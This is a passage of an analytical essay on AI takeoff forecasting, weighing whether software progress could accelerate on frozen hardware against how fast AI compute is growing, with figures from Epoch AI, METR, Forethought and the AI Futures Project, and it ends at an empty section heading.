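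They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, whereas the refinements researchers have added since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size.

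Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10^22 arithmetic operations, the size of a notable training run in 2023. At that size they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM, compared with about 20-fold at 10^16 operations. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain comes from two changes that matter more at larger scales, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Chinchilla scaling is a 2022 rule for how much training data to use with a model of a given size.

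Growing compute can make software appear to improve even when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that keeps the same transformer design and enlarges its training runs each year. Its software appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a simpler transformer. A hardware freeze would end this apparent progress immediately.

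It's harder to tell how much of the measured progress would remain if compute were frozen, because that depends on where it is frozen and which inventions count. The table gives four rough answers and the median r each would give if used in place of Forethought's 9/16. The second row comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which used an earlier version of the results with larger totals.

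| What the comparison includes | Share of the measured pace that survives | Median r |
|---|---|---|
| All changes since the LSTM, at 10^16 operations | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| All changes since the LSTM, at 10^18 operations | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| Only changes after the first transformers, at 2023 scale | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| All changes since the LSTM, at 2023 scale | 1 | 2.1 |

The middle rows are close to 9/16, which is mildly reassuring. The last row shows no loss, because a company that already had 2023-sized computers in 2012 would have gotten the transformer's full benefit as soon as someone invented it. Forecasts for frozen hardware therefore depend heavily on whether AI researchers would find another invention as important as the transformer. If they did, a large fixed stock of chips would be an advantage.

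These estimates are uncertain, partly because the experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they are meant to describe. If the difference in slope between the two designs' curves were 25% smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test changes in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and it's unclear how much those gains depend on scale.

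Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect of scale. They count "mixture of experts," a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the design's advantage grows with scale, reaching sevenfold in one and twentyfold in the other. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers drove much of the recent progress, and it also seems to work poorly on small models, though nobody has measured how its benefit changes with model size.

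Scale dependence could also make a software explosion more likely. If larger computers open up new methods, there could be many more to find in a takeoff that begins after several more years of compute growth. Forethought's notes give the example of a freeze at 10^32 operations per training run instead of 10^27. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to progress after the freeze, and could be either too high or too low.

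### When software outruns the hardware

Cunningham and colleagues' extreme model, in which capability equals min(S, T) × T, shows how badly historical estimates could mislead. Suppose a company's training compute, T, is fixed at 100. Improving its algorithms, S, from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them again to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, because the hardware is too small for the better algorithms.

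An outside researcher can't observe S directly. The usual method is to divide capability by training compute and call the result software.

| Actual software, S | Training compute, T | Capability | Software as an outsider would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 90,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

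In the last three rows, the company makes no algorithmic progress, yet measured software rises tenfold because the training runs get larger. If the research staff also grew, the outsider would conclude that hiring researchers had improved the software. An estimate of r from such data could be well above 1 even though more research on fixed hardware would achieve nothing.

Real companies are not in this position, because Gundlach and colleagues found some gains that are equally large at every scale. But a milder version of the problem affects most estimates of the software loop. These include Cunningham and colleagues' own calibration, which they acknowledge assumes that software progress doesn't favor large scales.

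### Researchers might look for different methods

In the same appendix, Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their computers kept getting larger. A company that expects to have four times as much compute next year has little reason to perfect methods for this year's training runs, but it would have strong reason to if compute stopped growing. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors concentrate on whatever the available resources make profitable. Academic researchers, who have far fewer chips than companies, already do some work on methods for small training runs.

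The reply is plausible, and if it is right, the scale adjustment to r is too large. But it doesn't show that enough such methods exist. A company that froze its hardware today would probably find improvements easily at first, because researchers have spent little time at the current scale. AI researchers working very fast could use up the easy improvements within months, and whether r stayed above 1 after that would depend on how many harder ones remained.

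A contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, provides a little evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report METR's finding that human contributors improve training speed by 1% for roughly every $2,500 of labor. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. So small training runs can be improved, but the agents METR tested in mid-2026 stopped making much progress sooner than people did. The agent result comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

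Companies could answer much of the question by training models of several sizes with both old and new methods. If the newer methods' advantage grows steeply with size, much of past progress depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such data because it would separate the effect of software from that of training compute. But the data would cover only the methods that researchers chose to look for, so it couldn't test the reply.

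To test that, a company could give one research team a fixed stock of chips and a fixed maximum training run for a year, and compare its progress with that of teams whose compute kept growing. If the fixed team kept pace at its own scale after a few months of adjustment, the historical estimates would need little correction for scale. If its progress slowed, 9/16 might be too generous. Human researchers alone could not reproduce the huge increase in labor that a takeoff would bring, so the company would have to give the team as many AI researchers as its chips could run.

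### Speed-ups in 2026

AI companies have recently reported faster progress, which may look like a more direct test. In August 2026, METR began an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic with access to internal data, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

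METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it rules out only a change in how fast training compute grew. Compute was still growing throughout, so we need to subtract its contribution to learn anything about frozen hardware.

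If compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Forethought assumes for the industry, and still contributes the same amount each year, the rest of the increase must come from software.

| Overall progress compared with the earlier pace | Software progress compared with its earlier pace | Overall progress if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 0.6 times |
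| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 0.9 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |

At METR's main estimate, Anthropic's progress after a freeze would be 40% faster than before AI sped it up. At an estimate of 1.4 times, it would be slightly slower than before. The last column also assumes that all the measured software progress would continue for a while after the freeze. If only 9/16 of it did, the pace at METR's main estimate would fall from 1.4 times the earlier pace to about 0.8 times.

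"Due to AI" is also ambiguous, because a company gets more research out of AI both when its models improve and when it assigns more chips to run them. With hardware frozen, growth from assigning more chips would soon run out. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a shortage of experiments is hard to detect while the supply of chips is growing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't separate these effects.

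Anthropic's safety policy doesn't distinguish between the two scenarios either. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speed-up must plausibly come from AI and not from an acceleration in compute or other inputs. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. A company could cross it with steadily growing compute and an r well below 1.

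Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its work. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of recent models and the faster release schedule. DeepMind had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. But a company can release models more often without improving them more each year, and release dates can't show how fast DeepMind's software would have improved without new chips.

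## How fast will compute grow over the next few years, and what could stop it?

The leading AI companies have been adding chips throughout the years these measurements cover, and they plan to add many more. The faster compute would grow during a takeoff, the less realistic a frozen-hardware scenario is. Growth over a few months is largely settled in advance, because new chips take a long time to make, house and power. Over several years, shortages, a financial crisis or a government decision could change it a lot.

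### The latest growth rates

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock of computing power now grows at a similar rate. If manufacturers sold the equivalent of 13 million H100s in 2025 and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. Growth of 2.6-fold is a little slower than the tripling of 2025 and the average of 3.3-fold a year that Epoch AI reported for the period since 2022, but faster than the 2.25-fold that Dean forecast.

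OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's total. The company had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data center power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold over the two years by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year over 2026 and 2027. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so its computing power would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

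OpenAI's plans imply much slower growth after that. According to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, the company told investors to expect 30 GW by 2030. Going from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 requires computing power to grow only 1.9-fold a year. OpenAI's spending plans also imply slower growth. Shilov's (2026) *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives a total of $856 billion for compute. If that covers 2026 through 2030 and starts from the $50 billion OpenAI expects to spend in 2026, spending grows about 65% a year. A dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing each year, so compute would grow roughly 2.1-fold a year on average.

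Anthropic ended 2025 with about 1.4 GW of compute. OpenAI's investor document projects that Anthropic will have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, though OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, totals Anthropic's announced deals at more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's has been growing threefold a year.

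The table shows the growth these figures imply over the three periods that matter most for takeoff forecasts. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows for 2026 onward assume that chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year.

| Compute | g_C | Growth in four months | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, 2025 | 1.10 | 1.44-fold | 3.0-fold | 27-fold |
| World capacity, latest figure | 0.96 | 1.38-fold | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
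| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 1.41 | 1.60-fold | 4.1-fold | 69-fold |
| OpenAI, forecast for 2026 and 2027 | 1.25 | 1.52-fold | 3.5-fold | 43-fold |
| OpenAI, forecast for 2028 to 2030 | 0.64 | 1.24-fold | 1.9-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Anthropic, OpenAI's forecast for 2026 and 2027 | 1.16 | 1.47-fold | 3.2-fold | 33-fold |

The fastest of these rates yields less than a third more compute than the slowest after four months, but ten times as much after three years. A modeler making a three-year forecast therefore has to decide which rate will last.

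Compute also grows at different rates for different uses, which a single growth rate doesn't capture. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. If this gap persists, a company that splits its new chips evenly between running AI researchers and running experiments will get more researchers per experiment every year. Experiments would then become scarce sooner than a model with only one compute variable predicts.

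### Why research compute can grow faster or slower than the world's stock

A company's compute grows faster than the world's when its share of the total rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If the two companies started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry produced chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth.

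Research compute can also grow more slowly than a company's total compute, because paying customers use the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply capacity. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on data centers and equipment in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concludes that even this would not meet demand. Serving customers is also lucrative. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to its investor prospectus (reported in Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

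A company's research compute grows more slowly than its total compute when research gets a shrinking share, as appears to have happened at OpenAI. OpenAI devoted about three-quarters of its compute spending to research and development in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. If its chips were divided in the same proportions, its research compute roughly tripled during 2025, while its total compute grew more than fourfold.

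Suppliers can also limit a company's compute. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves, and its prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs." This risk would be greatest during a takeoff, so a company could find it hardest to get a larger share of the world's chips when it most wanted one. If AI could do AI research, a chip would be worth far more to any company able to use it that way, and Google would have a strong reason not to rent more chips to a competitor.

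### How long new capacity takes

Suppliers take weeks to years to respond to new demand, depending on what is scarce. The table's times for grid connections and transformers come from the SuperDataScience podcast, and its time for memory and packaging lines comes from *The AI Memory Wall* by the pseudonymous blogger eli5defi, so these figures are rough. The contract is one Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 for several gigawatts of capacity (Anthropic, 2026).

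| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Installing chips after delivery | About three months in early 2025, a few weeks by late 2025 |
| From signing a large contract to the first new capacity | At least nine months |
| New production line for memory or chip packaging | 12 to 18 months |
| Connecting a data center to the power grid | 18 to 36 months |
| Getting transformers | Another 18 to 24 months |
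| New chip factory | Years |

In a takeoff lasting four months, a company could install chips that manufacturers had already made and rent chips that others were using. It couldn't get a new memory production line or power connection in that time, however much money it had. A company that signs a contract for computing capacity today also has to wait longer than four months for most of it. For example, Anthropic has secured up to 5 GW from Amazon but expected only about 1 GW by the end of 2026.

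The same delays limit how quickly setbacks can slow growth. If a supplier cancels an expansion or a town rejects a data center, it mostly affects chips that would have arrived a year or more later.

### What could slow growth

Memory is probably the tightest limit now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make in large quantities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes all three as effectively sold out and expects the bottleneck to continue through 2027. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply in 2025, so little is left to take from other buyers. Memory makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but this raises the price of phones, cars and game consoles.

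The shortage has held growth in chip production below what buyers would pay for, but production has still grown fast. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Chip factories are a more distant limit. In 2025, AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12% of the capacity to make advanced logic chips, the parts that do the calculations. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that manufacturers can therefore convert factories that make phone chips before they need to build many new ones. If better designs keep making each chip 1.35 times as powerful every year, as Dean assumed, the number of AI chips has to grow about 1.9-fold a year to sustain 2.5-fold growth in computing power. At that pace, AI would use all of today's advanced logic capacity in about three and a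 half years. New factories would extend this period, but it would be shorter if other industries refused to give up their chips.

Power is a common reason for delays. The research firm Gartner projects that power shortages will restrict 40% of AI data centers by 2027, according to SuperDataScience. Builders are still completing many data centers, though. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the industry, forecast that the world will add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027. They mention an investor who expects only about 25 GW, but they count more than 24 GW due that year at just 40 large sites where construction is well advanced.

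Even the investor's lower figure would allow compute to grow quickly. If all AI chips needed as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI's, those operating at the end of 2025 needed about 17 GW, and at the recent growth rate this would reach about 32 GW by the end of 2026. Allowing for more efficient chips, adding 25 GW in 2027 would then increase compute about 2.5-fold, and adding 50 GW would increase it about 3.6-fold. Both estimates assume that the new data centers are full of AI chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suspect they might not be, because memory and logic chips could become the main shortage in 2027 and 2028.

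AI companies have had less trouble raising money than getting memory chips. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced a $50 billion building program. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the program, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Most of the money for chips depends on a promise by Broadcom, which profits from the chip sales, to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders also committed $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on compute in the near term.

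Contracts already commit Anthropic to further growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations, most of them for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is nearly 1.8 times its annualized compute spending in the preceding quarter. Beyond that, growth depends increasingly on borrowing. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by five large cloud and technology companies was on course, by the third quarter, to exceed the cash their businesses generate. Higher interest rates or more cautious lenders would slow growth, probably a year or more later.

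Local opposition to data centers grew during 2026. On November 3, US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Days later, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expected capacity for 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that construction bans matter less than most people think, and their forecast already allows for delayed sites. Local votes can raise costs and push projects elsewhere, but they have little effect on half-built sites. Only much broader restrictions could stop growth, and those would take time to affect the number of chips in use.

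### What would produce a real freeze

For the world's stock of chips to freeze, sales would have to fall almost to zero, since even flat sales keep adding chips. A war, blockade or severe earthquake in Taiwan could cause this by stopping most of the world's production at once. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. It is building factories in the United States, Japan and Germany, which should reduce this risk over time. Huawei, whose chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain, accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, but losing ASML would mainly prevent expansion, since existing factories already have their machines.

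Governments could also agree to stop adding compute. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the supply. US controls on chip exports to China suggest how a freeze might work. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new restrictions took effect. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. If a freeze were announced in advance, buyers would probably stockpile chips before it began and smuggle some in afterward. An agreement that both governments wanted to enforce should leak less than controls that one imposes on the other.

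A financial collapse is the third way compute growth could stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to keep paying for compute even though its customers can leave at any time. If revenue at several AI companies fell short, lenders could stop financing new chips, and manufacturers would lose many of their orders.

A collapse could reduce an individual company's compute, not just freeze it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips it is leasing with Broadcom's support, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale. The chips would keep running for someone else, so Anthropic's compute would fall while the world's stock stayed the same.

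Epoch AI does not give a probability for any of these events in its reports on chip supply and financing. It says that rapid growth in AI spending is not guaranteed after 2026, but that there is no reason to expect AI progress to stop abruptly even if compute growth slows around 2029. Companies have signed roughly $1 trillion of binding data center leases in 2026, by SemiAnalysis's count. This suggests that they consider a financial collapse unlikely, although investors have misjudged booms before. The leases are very weak evidence about the chance of a war or a treaty. A freeze of the world's compute stock within the next few years therefore seems unlikely, but any precise probability would be a guess.

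If sales stopped, the stock would stay nearly constant for several years, because existing chips would keep running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though experts disagree about how many. About nine-tenths of the computing power at the end of 2025 came from chips sold in the previous two years. If sales had stopped then and every chip lasted exactly five years, the world would lose about 9% of its computing power within three years and a third within four. Developers usually stop training leading models on a chip design about four years after its release because better chips are available. In a freeze, they would have no better chips to switch to.

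Compute would also keep growing for a while after chip production stopped, because many chips that have been sold are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. If sales had stopped then, installing the rest would have raised the world's operating compute by 25%. During a takeoff that began at that time and lasted a few months, compute would have grown at close to its usual rate even if production had stopped completely.

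### Slowing growth as a third scenario

Compute growth is much more likely to slow than to stop. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how a slowdown would affect AI progress. They measure progress by METR's "time horizon," which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

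In their model, the time horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute. Software progress works as in the earlier case where experiments bind fully, so its growth rate settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, g_C, which gives

g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g_C

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. At OpenAI, each doubling of compute since 2018 has come with about one doubling of the time horizon. If that continued, OpenAI's planned compute growth of 3.5-fold a year through 2027 would double the time horizon about every seven months. Growth of 1.9-fold a year after that would double it only every 13 months.

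The model requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, partly because their developers had not increased the training data in proportion to model size. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families.

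One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend suggests. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

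These delays are probably somewhat too long. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software progress slows as soon as compute growth does, but argue that the adjustment would actually take months. With λ at 0.6, half the adjustment would take about a year at the historical growth rate of compute, and nearly two years if that rate halved. Software would improve faster than the model predicts during that time, and allowing for this would shorten the delays by roughly a year.

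The model's assumptions also rule out a software-only takeoff. Research labor contributes nothing to software progress, so a company with a million AI researchers would improve its software no faster than a company with none. This is equivalent to setting α to zero in the standard model, which makes r zero for any λ and β. An appendix adds human researchers and reaches the same result if growth in their number and growth in the company's compute slow together, but AI still cannot supply the labor in that version.

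Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. They chose it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they expect the model to fail if a software-only takeoff begins. Their forecast assumes that experiments limit research, so the slowdown and delays it projects are not evidence that they do. If AI labor does speed up research, software progress could accelerate just as the growth in chips slows, and a company might pass the 2033 milestone years earlier.

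## Why do modelers choose different scenarios for the same few years?

Any forecast of the next few years has to assume something about compute, and modelers with much the same evidence have made different assumptions. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model lets compute rise with spending and with research on chips, and Epoch AI's GATE model adds feedback from the wider economy. The frozen-hardware forecasts by Forethought and by Kokotajlo and Lifland came out in 2025. That December, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced its forecast with the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in which compute grows. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts that model's 33 parameters to 8 and also lets compute grow. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do almost everything people can.

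| Model | Compute | Stated reason | Headline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 takeoff model | Grows with spending and chip research | To include every input to AI progress | AGI in 2040 |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Grows with the economy | To include economic feedback | AGI in 2034 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Frozen | Companies can use better software almost at once, but better hardware takes time to produce | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
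| Forethought, August 2025 | Frozen | To estimate conservatively what software could do alone | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one, and 20% of ten |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Grows, but more slowly in the 2030s | To account for a company's growing supply of chips | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automating coding, 43% within three |
| METR, February 2026 | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly | To match Epoch AI's estimates, and later the AI Futures Model | AI can do over 99% of AI research in 2032 |

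The disagreement is smaller than the table suggests, because these forecasts cover different periods. Davidson's model, GATE and METR's model mainly predict when AI will be able to do research or most other work. That will take years, and nobody proposes holding the supply of chips constant until then. The two frozen-hardware forecasts start once AI can do much or all of the research. Davidson let compute grow in his 2023 forecast of the approach to AGI, but held it fixed in the Forethought paper he co-authored two years later.

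The AI Futures Model covers both periods, so it offers the best chance to see how growing compute affects a takeoff. GATE and Davidson's model also continue past full automation, but the AI Futures Project notes that their creators don't claim to model that period well. Their forecast dates also become outdated quickly. For example, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

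### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The 2025 takeoff forecast starts from a thought experiment in which people do all the research on a fixed supply of hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a company's researchers would need about 4 years to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher, another 19 to make it vastly better than any human researcher, and 95 more to make it vastly better than people at everything else. AI would speed up this work 5-fold at the start and 2,000-fold by the end, so 118 years of human research would take about one year. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes leaving out new chips as a simplification.

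The December 2025 model starts from a less demanding milestone, the "automated coder," which can replace a company's whole coding staff but need not be 30 times as fast. The company gets more compute every year. The model also divides research skill into coding and "research taste," the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and taste multiplies the value of each one, so doubling taste doubles the research produced with the same chips.

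With Lifland's estimates, the new model predicts a slower takeoff, with a median of about five years from an automated coder to superintelligence. But measured from a superhuman coder, 38% of simulated takeoffs are at least as fast as AI 2027's median. Very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less common than in the 2025 forecast, which the AI Futures Project attributes to growing compute.

Growing compute is a good explanation for the drop in very slow takeoffs. In the median case, a 1% improvement in software raises taste by about 0.25% and makes further improvements about 0.32% harder to find. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take about 20% longer than the last, and the takeoff would fade. (In AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.) New chips prevent this because they allow more experiments, as well as larger training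 runs that improve taste.

In a rough calculation from the model's default values, software growth settles at about 13 times the growth rate of compute if code is never scarce and taste has no upper limit. Even if compute grew only 25% a year, software would improve about 20-fold a year. The multiple is fragile because 0.25 and 0.32 are so close, and raising 0.32 to 0.4 would reduce it from 13 to about 6.

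The AI Futures Project attributes the decline in very fast takeoffs mainly to its new treatment of taste, or skill at choosing experiments. Growing compute can't explain the decline, since new chips only speed up takeoff. The project estimated how quickly AI's taste will improve from how quickly AI passed through the range of human ability on other tasks, and the result was less aggressive than AI 2027's assumptions. In 38% of simulations, better taste alone would make each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027.

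Comparing the two forecasts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the compute assumption. That would require running the new model twice with the same estimates, and freezing compute in one run once the automated coder arrives.

An exchange below the AI Futures Project's announcement comes closer to such a test. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, changed the setting for how quickly coding ability improves in the project's model, and the takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the project's developers then used different settings to delay the automated coder to about 2040 and got takeoffs of nearly the same length each time. The developer concluded that later takeoffs are slower mainly because compute is growing more slowly by then, although the settings may also have affected the takeoff directly.

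Kokotajlo has the opposite intuition, that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because companies will have accumulated so many chips. Both effects are plausible, because a company in 2040 would have far more compute than one in 2030, but its compute would probably be growing more slowly.

Modeling compute in more detail also led the AI Futures Project to expect automation later. With median estimates, the projected arrival of the superhuman coder moved back about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of that delay, and counting experiment compute as an input to research accounts for about another. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. If the developer's explanation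 is right, an earlier start also implies a somewhat faster takeoff.

### Two kinds of caution

Forethought's model conservatively leaves out compute growth, and full automation of AI research drives its progress. METR's model lets compute grow, but makes the conservative assumption that AI never automates all of AI research and that the remaining human work always limits the pace. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, for example, people can concentrate on the other 1% and get 100 times as much done.

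A software explosion on frozen hardware is impossible in METR's model. Even with the most favorable values in Kwa's ranges, a 1% improvement in software raises research output by only 0.23% through automation, while making further improvements at least 0.3% harder to find, so progress would fade if compute and staff stopped growing. With both growing, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 in most simulations, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold.

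At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and staff doubling, software growth would settle at about 4.6-fold a year once AI does most of the research. Growth in compute, which depends on new chips, would account for more than 80% of that rate. Someone can therefore expect dramatic progress by the mid-2030s without believing in a software explosion, as long as compute keeps growing.

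The two conservative models can't be combined into a single lower bound, because one relies on full automation and the other on new chips. Forethought's results are also hard to compare with those of growing-compute models. By Forethought's rough calculation, its model gives a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median, compared with 38% in the AI Futures Model. Different assumptions about compute may explain some of the gap, but the two models also start from different milestones and estimate the strength of the software loop differently.

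### When better AI attracts more investment

METR's model and the AI Futures Model both assume that compute follows a schedule that doesn't depend on how good AI becomes. In Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, investment responds to AI progress. The AI Futures Project agrees that compute would respond, and thinks its model underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years. The model leaves out AI's contributions to chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which would increase the supply of compute.

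Lifland corrects for this by judgment. He raises the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence from 26% to 30% within one year, and from 43% to 60% within three years. He does this partly because AI researchers might switch to work that needs fewer experiments, but the large change at three years is mainly because of hardware and economic automation. His own median for the whole takeoff is two years, compared with the model's five.

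The best argument for a fixed schedule is that chips take a long time to make. Lifland accepts that hardware has longer lead times than software but thinks a year might be enough for hardware to matter substantially. His adjustments of 4 percentage points at one year and 17 at three are consistent with both views.

If investors expect AI to automate research, they will pay for data centers years before the takeoff begins. Those data centers will open during the takeoff even if nobody orders another chip. A modeler who bases the hardware schedule on companies' existing plans already counts this investment, while one who freezes hardware leaves it out.

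### Does software progress depend on growing compute?

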